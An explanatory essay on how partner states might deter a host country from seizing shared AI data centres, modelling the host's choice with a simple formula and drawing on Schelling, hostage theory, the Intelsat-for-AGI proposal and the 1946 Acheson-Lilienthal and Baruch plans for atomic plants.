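# Deterring the seizure of shared AI hardware: guards, sanctions, hostages and retaliation

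## Who would share AI hardware, and why might a host seize it?

Shared AI hardware means AI chips and data centres that several states own, govern or depend on jointly. One reason to share is cost. The largest AI systems need more computing power than most states can buy alone, and a state that buys none depends on those that do. States can pool money for a common facility, but it has to be built in territory that one state, the host, controls with its own police, courts and army. The partners, the other states with a stake in the hardware, rely on an agreement. If the host breaks the agreement and takes sole control, whether by force, by decree or in small steps, it commits a seizure. Diplomats faced the same problem in 1946, when they drew up plans for shared atomic plants. For AI, the question is whether the threat of retaliation can deter a host from attempting a seizure.

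### What a host would hold

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A developer uses them to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model. Anyone who can read the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. A data centre is a building that keeps thousands of these chips powered, cooled and connected.

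*Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) points out that a data centre needs land, substations, transformers, transmission lines and often a good deal of cooling water. One planned German site will draw as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. Both figures favour a host, because it regulates the grid that supplies the electricity and 120 people are few enough for a government to keep on, pressure or replace. But the researchers who design training runs may work abroad, and a host could lose them on the day it seizes the site.

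Partners who lost a site could not quickly build another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a single training run in 2030 could occupy tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, draw 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. The estimate extrapolates 2024 trends, and Belfield grants that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken it. Rebuilding would also be hard because only one to three companies operate at many steps of the supply chain, whereas each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Having so few suppliers also hurts a host, which will want the next generation of chips after a seizure and may find nobody willing to sell them.

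Legal ownership of a data centre does not guarantee control of it. Several governments can claim jurisdiction over it: the one on whose land it stands, the one where the operating company has its headquarters, and the one whose citizens' data it stores. Whether a claim gives a government actual control depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. A host determined to seize the hardware has already decided to disregard the agreements. It can put pressure on the company through its local staff and property, and it holds nearly all the enforcement power at the site.

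### How far states share hardware today

No group of states yet runs a joint project to build the most advanced AI, though at least the middle powers have a motive to start one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some technological choice.

Europe's supercomputers are the closest existing example of shared AI hardware. The European Union and the participating states buy them through a common body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under its founding regulation, the Joint Undertaking owns the high-end machines but entrusts each one's operation to a "hosting entity", which represents a single member state or a consortium of them. The network has 14 supercomputers and 38 participating countries, and Canada is joining, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*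 (2026).

EuroHPC is a poor guide to how tempting seizure could be, though, because a state that seized one of its machines would gain a useful computer but no great lead over anyone. The machines serve mainly civilian research and industry, and under the regulation, a host that receives ownership of one simply reimburses its residual value. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by TechSpot, thinks such cooperation will matter little without massive construction while the United States builds gigawatt-scale clusters.

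Two newer European ventures are devoted to AI. On 2 December 2026, seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. The participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the tens of millions in Belfield's projection. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The EU also wants "AI gigafactories", which the Commission expects to cost at least €4–5 billion each. The EU has asked for a mainly industry-led model, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), so states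 would not run these sites.

### A worked design: Intelsat for AGI

Shared AI projects worth seizing exist only as proposals. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than the humans who now do them. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. He offers the proposal tentatively and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

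The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would promise not to train any model above a set size (initially 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. If they kept that promise, the project's data centres would hold the most capable AI in the member states, and perhaps in the world.

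Votes depend on investment. The United States holds 52 percent and the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them. The rest goes to later investors and to countries that respect the limits. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

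This gives the partners a real say while the agreement holds, but much less once it breaks. The draft treaty lists enforcement among the major decisions, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block any measure against itself. After an American seizure, the partners would have to rely on whatever they could do without a vote of the organisation.

MacAskill acknowledges the danger that the United States might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, partly because the country would otherwise be unlikely to join and partly because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other founding countries. To guard against a takeover, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also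 encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the decryption key, so that nobody could read the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers have known for decades how to split a secret into nine pieces so that any six restore it and five reveal nothing.

Although MacAskill does not draw this out, six founders could decrypt the weights even if the United States were not among them. After an American seizure, the other eight would still hold half of the project's computing power, and six of them could decrypt the weights and carry on. The United States would therefore have no monopoly, and for a time it would be unable to read the weights.

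MacAskill concedes in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the US plausibly would not accept the kill switches. He mentions a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own fraction if it believes that others are breaking the terms. Partners could then reduce what a host gains by seizing the hardware, but the host would still have its own chips. MacAskill also says he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

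### Why the temptation comes late

A host has good reasons to keep its word while the project is being built. MacAskill writes that partners would give the United States a share of the cost, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Most of these benefits lose their value once the system is built, which is when he worries about a seizure. By then the partners have spent their money and the chips are installed. If the system is AGI by his definition, it can also do the foreign engineers' work. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would still have leverage through their role in making new chips, but only for as long as the host needs more of them.

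Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because everyone can see at the start that one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The prize, meaning what the host gains if it keeps the seized hardware working for itself, grows as the AI improves. It might eventually be a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder no longer needs to fear other states' retaliation. Even a host that isn't seeking gain may regard seizure as self-defence if it believes a rival is about to overtake the project while nine governments argue over the next step.

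Intelsat's history offers some reassurance, but it is a limited precedent for AI. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped its share at 40 percent and took the management of the system away from an American company. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had expected to lose its dominance and let it happen. But the United States would have gained little by seizing the satellites, because they were useless without ground stations, which other countries had to build or let Americans build. A host of AI hardware, by contrast, needs no foreign help to use it if it has a working data centre, a power supply and readable weights.

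### What technical locks can do

Kill switches and split keys are technical locks that stop hardware or weights from working without the partners' consent. They can turn a quick seizure into a long project, which gives the partners time to notice, negotiate, cut off supplies or act. During very fast AI progress, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. But a lock can only delay a state that has the hardware, its engineers and no deadline. Security engineers commonly measure protection by the effort and time an attacker needs, and a determined government has plenty of both. Once the host has shut the partners out, they can no longer inspect or repair what they installed. Even if the host never gets access to the old weights, it still has the building and the people to start again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records that schemes for controlling computing power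 meet resistance from countries that suspect protectionism and American dominance, so politics may weaken the locks before anyone tests them. Nobody knows how long a given lock would hold out against a major state, because no state has had such a valuable target to work on.

### Punishment, denial and four instruments

If locks only delay the host, the partners need to deter it from seizing the hardware. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the host after a seizure. Deterrence by denial means making a seizure unlikely to gain the host anything worth having. A threat of punishment must be large and believable enough to outweigh the value of the hardware, so it is least reliable when the hardware is most valuable. Denial depends on whether the partners can keep the hardware from working for the host on the host's own territory, not on how much harm the host will accept.

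Partners have four main instruments, and they can combine them.

Guards from several countries could protect the data centre. A force strong enough to hold the building would deter seizure by denial, but few hosts would tolerate a foreign garrison of that size. A smaller tripwire force would deter seizure by the threat of punishment. Its troops would be too few to win, but they would be posted so that attacking them draws in the states that sent them.

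Sanctions agreed in advance would cut off a host that seized the hardware from trade, finance or new chips. They deter mainly by punishment, and partly by denial where the hardware needs foreign parts to keep running. Agreeing on them beforehand is meant to keep the partners from arguing over how to respond when the host has the most to offer each of them for staying out of it.

In deterrence theory, a hostage is something of value that one party places in another's power and loses if it breaks its word. It is usually an asset, such as money in a foreign bank or a factory on foreign soil. Giving hostages can suit a host that wants others to believe its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, since rivals who feared that might take extreme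 preventive action. One way to back such a promise would be to leave assets in other states' hands.

The last instrument is the partners' threat to destroy the hardware, by remote switch, sabotage or military attack, before the host can profit from it. This is the plainest form of denial, because the host gains nothing from a ruined data centre. Carrying out the threat would also destroy what the partners paid for, and a military attack would strike the territory of a state that may be an ally, may have nuclear weapons, and would have had time to prepare.

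## When is a threat enough to stop a seizure?

A threat is enough when the host expects to do at least as well by keeping the agreement as by breaking it. That depends on what the host would gain and lose, and how likely it thinks each consequence is. Writing the comparison as a formula makes it easier to see which parts the partners can change.

### The host's calculation

Suppose first that nobody threatens the host. Let S be the value to the host of staying in the agreement, which includes its share of the computing power, the partners' money and engineers, and a supply of new chips. Let V be the value of the prize. The host keeps the agreement only if S is at least as large as V.

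Partners can make seizure less attractive in several ways. They may keep the hardware from working for the host, and if d is the chance that they succeed, the host can expect only (1 − d)V from a seizure. They may also punish the host. If P is the harm that the punishment does and r is the chance that the partners inflict it, seizure costs the host rP on average. Finally, the host may have left a hostage in the partners' hands. If the hostage is worth H to the host, which would lose it with probability h, seizure costs a further hH. So the host refrains if

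S ≥ (1 − d)V − rP − hH

The values and probabilities are the host's own estimates, because the host acts on those. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the host is indifferent to risk and that punishment is equally likely whether or not the hardware keeps working.

Suppose S is 100, V is 300 and d is 0.3, so the expected prize is 210. A punishment of 100 with probability 0.5 reduces this by 50, and a hostage worth 100 that the host would lose with probability 0.8 reduces it by another 80. Seizure is then worth 80 to the host, which is less than S, so the host refrains. If V rises to 400, seizure is worth 150 and the host seizes the hardware, even though the partners' threats have not changed.

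The numbers are invented, but they show that a small difference can change the result. Each row below changes only one quantity.

| Quantity | In the example | The host seizes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in (S) | 100 | below 80 |
| Prize (V) | 300 | above about 329 |
| Chance of denial (d) | 0.3 | below about 0.23 |
| Chance of punishment (r) | 0.5 | below 0.3 |
| Chance of losing the hostage (h) | 0.8 | below 0.6 |

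A host that puts the chance of denial at 0.2 when it is really 0.3 will therefore seize the hardware and may regret it. Unlike the other threats, denial also has an effect that grows with the prize. Raising d by 0.1 takes 30 off the value of seizure when V is 300 and 40 when V is 400, while raising r by 0.1 takes off 10 in both cases. This difference matters most if V becomes very large.

V should also allow for the danger of the AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. It assumes racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and finds that pausing can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough. The paper does not model the seizure of shared hardware, but the same reasoning applies if a host working alone would take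 risks that the joint project avoids. With V at 400, a 15 percent chance of losing the prize and suffering a harm of 100 instead would reduce the value of seizure from 150 to 97.5. The host would then narrowly refrain, but only if its leaders believed in the risk.

### The value of staying in

S is a stream of yearly benefits. Suppose the agreement gives the host a benefit s each year, and the host values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit today. The fraction is lower if the host is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. The whole stream is worth s + δs + δ²s + …, which adds up to s/(1 − δ).

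With s at 10 and δ at 0.9, the stream is worth 100, as in the example. If the host comes to care less about later years and δ falls to 0.8, the stream is worth only 50. Seizure is still worth 80, because the prize and the threats haven't changed, so the host now seizes the hardware. A fall in the yearly benefit can also lead to seizure. If the partners' engineers and money become less useful once the AI works, and s drops from 10 to 7, the stream is worth 70 even with δ at 0.9, which is less than the 80 from seizure.

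The economist Thomas Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side values its future dealings with the other. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he recommended dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating on the current instalment. Partners could apply this to AI hardware by delivering chips in batches, but a trained model is hard to hand over in instalments. More generally, the sociologist Werner Raub notes in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) that future dealings cannot restrain someone who meets a "golden opportunity", a single chance to cheat that is worth more than all the business to come.

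### Why a host may doubt the partners

The host has good reason to wonder whether r is as high as the partners claim. The partners want the host to expect punishment, but once a seizure has happened, punishing the host cannot undo it, and they will probably lose trade, money or lives by doing so. Schelling's essay, which became a chapter of his 1960 book, deals with this kind of threat. The threatener never wants to carry out the threat, but can gain by arranging to have no choice.

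Schelling explains the idea with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 if he had to. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is above his limit, so he cannot go higher than $16,000. If the seller knows this, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price. He has changed what the seller can expect of him by giving up some of his freedom.

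The seller can defeat this trick by offering the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. A host that has seized a data centre could likewise offer each partner separately some use of the AI in return for dropping the punishment. Schelling's answer is to make cancelling the bet expensive, for instance by betting with many people at once. Partners might do something similar by writing the punishment into each country's law, so that the host would have to persuade several parliaments.

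In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling writes that an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an attacker has to assume that it will fight. The decision to start a clash then rests with the attacker. Tripwire forces and automatic sanctions rely on the same logic. But if the host is not deterred, or if the partners mistake an accident for a seizure, the partners are stuck with a response that they may no longer want.

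Reputation is a looser form of commitment. A partner with stakes in several data centres has a reason to punish the first seizure even at a loss, because the other hosts will see how it responds. That reason mostly disappears if only one centre is worth seizing. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* observes that a threat that works is never carried out, so even twenty years without a seizure would give the host no new evidence of what the partners would do.

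### What makes a good hostage

A hostage avoids part of this difficulty because the partners already hold it. They can make the host suffer without sending troops or giving up trade, so the example sets h higher than r. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes nuclear deterrence as a modern exchange of hostages, in which each side can kill the other's population even though the people stay at home. He argues that hostages may be the only way for enemies to strike a bargain when no court can enforce a promise.

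Raub works out how large a hostage must be. In his basic game, one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. If abuse pays better, a sensible first player never trusts, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But if the second player hands over something that he loses if he abuses the trust, the first player can safely trust him as long as this hostage is worth more to him than the gain from cheating. In the example, a host that faced no other threat would gain 200 by seizing the hardware, so even a hostage that it was certain to lose would have to be worth that much. The chances of denial and punishment reduce the gain to 60, so a hostage worth 75 is enough at an 80 percent chance of loss, and a smaller hostage is easier to find.

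A host may agree to give a hostage because it gets better terms in return. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines how firms use hostages in this way to support trade. Suppose a supplier must buy special equipment to serve one customer, who may cancel the order. The product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The equipment costs 10, which the supplier cannot recover, and making the product costs another 20. If the customer can cancel freely, Williamson's formulas give a break-even price of about 35.5. If the customer posts a bond of 10, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to 30. The customer's average gain, after allowing for lost bonds, rises from 20.8 to 22.

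Partners who pay for a data centre on foreign soil are in the same position as Williamson's supplier, so a host that offers them a hostage can ask for something in return, such as a larger share of the computing power or the right to host the site. The parallel is weaker on the size of the hostage, because Williamson's customer covers the cost of the wasted equipment, while the partners need a hostage large enough to outweigh what the host would gain from a seizure.

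A supplier can use a money bond to cover its loss, but a supplier who would like to keep the money may also provoke a cancellation or find a technical excuse to declare one. A hostage should therefore be valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, gives the dated example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one because her captors will be less inclined to keep her.

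Williamson notes that a hostage with no value to the holder works well for identifying trustworthy customers, because an unreliable customer won't risk something precious. However, it doesn't compensate a supplier who has been cheated. Partners in an AI project would probably accept that drawback, since they mainly want to prevent a seizure and no realistic payment would make up for one. They could favour assets that only the host can use well, rather than cash.

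However, a hostage that is useless to its holder creates another difficulty, because the giver may suspect that the holder won't take it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a case from England's twelfth-century civil war. John Marshall, who held Newbury Castle, promised King Stephen that he would surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshall replied that he had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen spared William. The king had overestimated both what William was worth to his father (H in the formula) and what he himself would gain from the boy's death once the promise was broken (h).

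### Seeing the breach and rewarding restraint

Partners can punish only what they notice and agree to call a seizure. A host that controls the site can begin with steps that each have an innocent explanation. It might delay an inspector's visa, put its own staff on the night shift for safety reasons, and later reserve some of the chips for an emergency. Schelling calls these salami tactics. His example is a child who, told not to go into the water, sits with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. Each step seems too small to quarrel over.

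A single enormous punishment is a poor deterrent, because nobody believes that partners would impose it over something as small as a visa. Schelling suggests attaching smaller penalties to the individual steps. Penalising the first refused inspection also shows that the partners are serious about penalising the next. The trigger should be an act that everyone can see, even if it does little harm, and the penalty should be equally visible. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for Europe, announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. Schelling notes that it had not fixed the normal amounts, so nobody could have told whether a country had gained or lost, and few took the announcement seriously.

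Small steps can also work for the punisher. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman got them to leave without attacking, by stopping further supplies to the French army until they did. But Schelling stresses that the army depended entirely on American supplies. A host that has seized working chips, by contrast, can keep using them while it waits for the partners to give in.

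A threat deters only if the host expects to be treated better for staying loyal than for seizing the hardware, and the difference must be large enough to outweigh what it would gain by seizure. The threat must therefore also leave the host a safe way to comply. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if stopping means that nobody shoots. Suppose the host in the example thinks that the partners will punish it with probability 0.2 even if it stays loyal, perhaps because they distrust its government or want its share of the project. Staying in is then worth 80, the same as seizure, so the host will seize if it thinks punishment is any more likely. It will also seize if it expects to lose more than a fifth of the hostage's value despite keeping its word.

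Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that coercion needs a credible assurance as well as a credible threat, and that assurances depend on power and on a reputation for restraint. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that coercion by strong states succeeds only about a third of the time, often because the target expects punishment whether or not it complies. In what he calls the assurance dilemma, steps that make a threat more convincing can make the promise of restraint less so. His cases are attempts to halt the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The success rate does not carry over directly to a host, which would only have to leave things as they are. Persuading a state to do nothing is usually easier than making it change course, because it need not be seen to give in.

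The dilemma would still arise if, for example, the partners secretly prepared to sabotage the data centre so that they could respond to a seizure within hours. If the host discovered the preparations, it might conclude that an attack was coming anyway and seize the hardware to protect it. Partners could reduce this fear by publishing the conditions under which they would act, and by returning some of the assets they hold hostage on a fixed schedule while the host keeps its word.

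### Who decides in the host state

The analysis so far assumes that the host is a single actor with one set of interests. In practice a president, a cabinet or a few generals would decide, and they might gain from a seizure that leaves their country worse off. The most capable AI could help a leader win an election or watch opponents, while the sanctions hurt the public.

In the example, suppose a leader enjoys a tenth of the benefits of staying in and would bear a tenth of the punishment and of the lost hostage, but would get a fifth of the prize. Staying in is worth 10 to the leader, while seizure is worth 29 (an expected prize of 42 minus expected costs of 13). The leader therefore orders the seizure, even though it is worth only 80 to the country and staying in is worth 100. A leader who may lose office soon also puts little weight on later years, and so may care too little about the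 agreement's future benefits even when bearing a fair share of the costs.

Partners therefore have to find out what matters to the people who will decide whether to seize the hardware. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that using a power to hurt requires knowing "what an adversary treasures". A state's foreign reserves may mean little to a ruler whose own money is elsewhere. *Punishing the Prince*, by the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, argues for aiming punishment at leaders rather than at nations. If the partners promise to restore normal relations once the leader goes, citizens and rivals have a reason to remove him. How well this works depends on whether they can remove him, and control of advanced AI might make that much harder. Personal penalties can also backfire after a seizure, because a leader who expects prison on leaving office will try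 to stay.

The people who carry out a seizure may not answer to the government. A security service could seize the site because it believes politicians are giving away a national asset. Schelling observes that a threat cannot deter an adversary who is too weak to control those he represents. In that case, partners would need a way to reach the officers at the site, or to warn the government early enough for it to stop them.

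## How did planners in 1946 mean to protect shared atomic plants?

In early 1946, American planners proposed spreading the plants among the great powers, so that a state that seized the ones on its soil would gain little over the others. In June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, added fixed penalties for offenders. No authority ever ran plants under either scheme, so nobody knows whether they would have deterred a seizure. The remaining evidence is some careful reasoning about the problem and a record of the terms the Soviet Union refused to sign.

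### Plants spread among nations

US Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee on the international management of atomic energy, chaired by Dean Acheson. Acheson sought help from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The board, which included business executives and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (16 March 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

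The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every dangerous atomic plant, including those like Hanford and Oak Ridge, which had made the material for America's bombs. Nations and companies could keep the harmless activities. But the Authority's plants would still be located within individual countries, and the consultants did not think it could defend them by force "from the overwhelming power of the nation in which they are situated". They thought a UN guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token.

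They relied instead on where the plants were located. The Authority's charter would include a plan for siting plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. Security would determine which countries got a plant. A chosen country could then decide where to put it within its borders, and the Authority could hand over the electricity for that country to distribute, which would give the host a regular benefit from keeping the agreement.

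The consultants added technical safeguards. The Authority would design its plants to minimize the danger they posed, keep its stockpiles small, and "denature" the material where practicable, mixing in other forms of the same element so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a difficult separation. Like the locks on AI hardware, these measures would delay a host without stopping it. The consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would give other states an unmistakable warning, and they could use that time to prepare.

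### How a balance changes the host's calculation

In the formula from the previous section, a balance reduces the prize without changing the threats. Suppose the prize is 300, of which the plants are worth 80 to the host and the lead over other states is worth 220. If the other states can match the host at once, the lead disappears and seizure is worth only 80. The agreement is worth 100, so the host refrains even though nobody has threatened it. But if the host keeps even a tenth of the lead's value, seizure is worth 102, which is more than the agreement.

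A balance works better when the partners also make threats. In the earlier example, threats alone failed to stop the host once the prize rose to 400. If 320 of that comes from the lead, a balance that removes a quarter of the lead cuts the value of seizure from 150 to 94, and the host refrains.

How much of the host's lead remains depends on timing. Suppose the host needs *a* months after the seizure to make useful weapons, the other states need *b* months, and they start *D* months after the host. The host is then the only one with weapons for *D* + *b* − *a* months. If everyone needs 12 months and the others take two months to decide, the host leads by two months. If the host has prepared in secret and needs only six months, it leads by eight. Once the others decide, they have *a* − *D* months to act before the host has any weapons, which is ten months in the first case and four in the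 second.

If one country seized the shared plants on its soil, the consultants' remedy was, in effect, for the other hosts to seize theirs. In its discussion of the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the plan would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". That would protect the United States from surprise, but the Authority would be finished and an arms race would begin. A host that expected the others to take over their plants soon would also have a reason to take over its own first. The consultants promised security only to the major powers, so a small country with no plant on its soil would still have needed a protector.

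A balance is attractive because it can work without anyone carrying out a threat. Its designers still expected other states to respond to a seizure. During the drafting, one of them imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and needs about a year to produce a bomb. In this scenario, the other members go to war with conventional weapons, and the plant is their first target.

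Baruch's aide John Hancock doubted that states would act on a year's warning. In a memorandum about a discussion with Oppenheimer in April 1946, he recalled that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, yet other countries had not prepared. He thought that official information would not have made them fight either.

### Baruch's penalties

Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal on 14 June. He kept the Authority and the worldwide distribution of its plants. But Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, also asked for penalties set in advance, as serious as the nations might wish and as immediate and certain as possible. They would apply to five offences:

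- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities
- running dangerous projects without a licence or against its terms

The offence of interference would have covered many of the small steps a host might take to gradually push the Authority out before openly seizing a plant. Baruch also suggested punishing individuals, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

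Baruch thought a state could produce a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had also estimated a year, but for making enough weapons to matter in a war, whereas Baruch meant a single bomb and granted that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. They thought a year would give other states time to defend themselves, while he thought it far too short for a long debate about what to do. He also had less faith than they did in denaturing, which he said the public seemed to have overestimated as a safety measure.

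Baruch was concerned about delay, so he wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto, but only for violations of the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, the Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all agreed. Any of the five could therefore have seized the plants on its own soil and blocked the penalty.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal conceded that their own plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. According to a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan also depended on US-Soviet cooperation.

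### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty that would outlaw them first. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* would ban making and using atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that week.

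At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan one-sided and said it came from a wish to secure a monopoly in atomic energy for one country. He also objected that it postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because the ban had to wait for a complete system of control. He argued that states had agreed to ban poison gas, so they could also agree to ban atomic weapons and continue working on inspection afterwards.

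*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives some support to his complaint about a monopoly. The Authority would first take control of raw materials. The existing plants would stay in the United States, and others would follow elsewhere over a period of years. During those years the United States would have hosted nearly all the plants and would also have had bombs. The consultants pointed out that it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. The Soviet Union would thus have had to accept international control well before it got the balance that was meant to protect it.

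Gromyko defended the veto in July 1946, saying it would be wrong, and perhaps fatal, to undermine unanimity among the great powers. The Soviet Union had few allies in the UN and could expect to lose a vote on whether it had committed an offence.

The commission voted on its report on 30 December 1946. Ten of its twelve members approved it, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Baruch then resigned, according to Time's *Atomic Diplomacy*. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) kept Baruch's rule that no legal right, "by veto or otherwise", should protect a wilful violator, although the drafting committee had been unable to agree on those words. The commission had held only preliminary discussions about seizure. It considered the main questions political, but thought technical measures could reduce the military advantage of seizing a plant.

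Two more reports followed. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports, and in November 1949 the General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. The ten votes out of twelve fit that finding, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

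The Soviets might have refused even if the terms had been better. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. The dispute over the veto may therefore have mattered less than it seemed to.

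### Who would have punished a great power?

If the Soviet Union had given up its veto and later seized a plant, punishing it could easily have meant war with one of the strongest armies in the world. Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to punishment without providing the troops to carry it out. The United States knew this from its own case. It had supported the veto during the UN Charter negotiations because the administration would not let other countries order American forces into action. When Baruch asked the American military chiefs about his plan, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, although General Spaatz supported them.

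The veto gave a violator somewhat less legal protection than the quarrel suggests. It could stop the Security Council from ordering a penalty, but the UN Atomic Energy Commission observed that a violation might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which states can use without the Council's prior approval. However, that right applies to an armed attack, and a state that seizes a plant on its own territory has not obviously attacked anyone. An American memorandum suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include preliminary steps towards an atomic attack.

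Baruch's plan combined penalties with a balance of plants among countries, and the two support each other. States with their own plants have less to fear from an offender once the year of warning is over, so they may be readier to punish it. Penalties can also deter a host that would be content with a small lead. But spreading the plants gives every host a stock it could use for weapons. If six countries have plants and the threat of punishment no longer deters them, all six could have atomic weapons in about a year.

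### What carries over to AI hardware

Like the atomic plants, AI data centres are large, stay in one place and are hard to hide. Their chips are easy to count and divide, so a treaty can specify how many each host gets. Intelsat for AGI already follows this principle, with half of its computing power outside the United States. But spreading chips across distant sites slows training, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data.

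The balance planned in 1946 also depended on a monopoly. Only the Authority could own dangerous plants, so planners didn't have to count any others, and Baruch could call visible operation by anyone else "an unambiguous danger signal". By contrast, states and companies already own huge numbers of AI chips. After a seizure, a host with a large national industry could add its own chips to its half of the shared ones and end up far ahead of its partners. A balance for AI would have to count or limit the hardware outside the project.

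It is also unclear how much computing power a partner would need. A country with a few dozen atomic bombs may be able to deter one with hundreds, but nobody knows whether a country with half as much AI as its rival would be nearly as safe or hopelessly behind.

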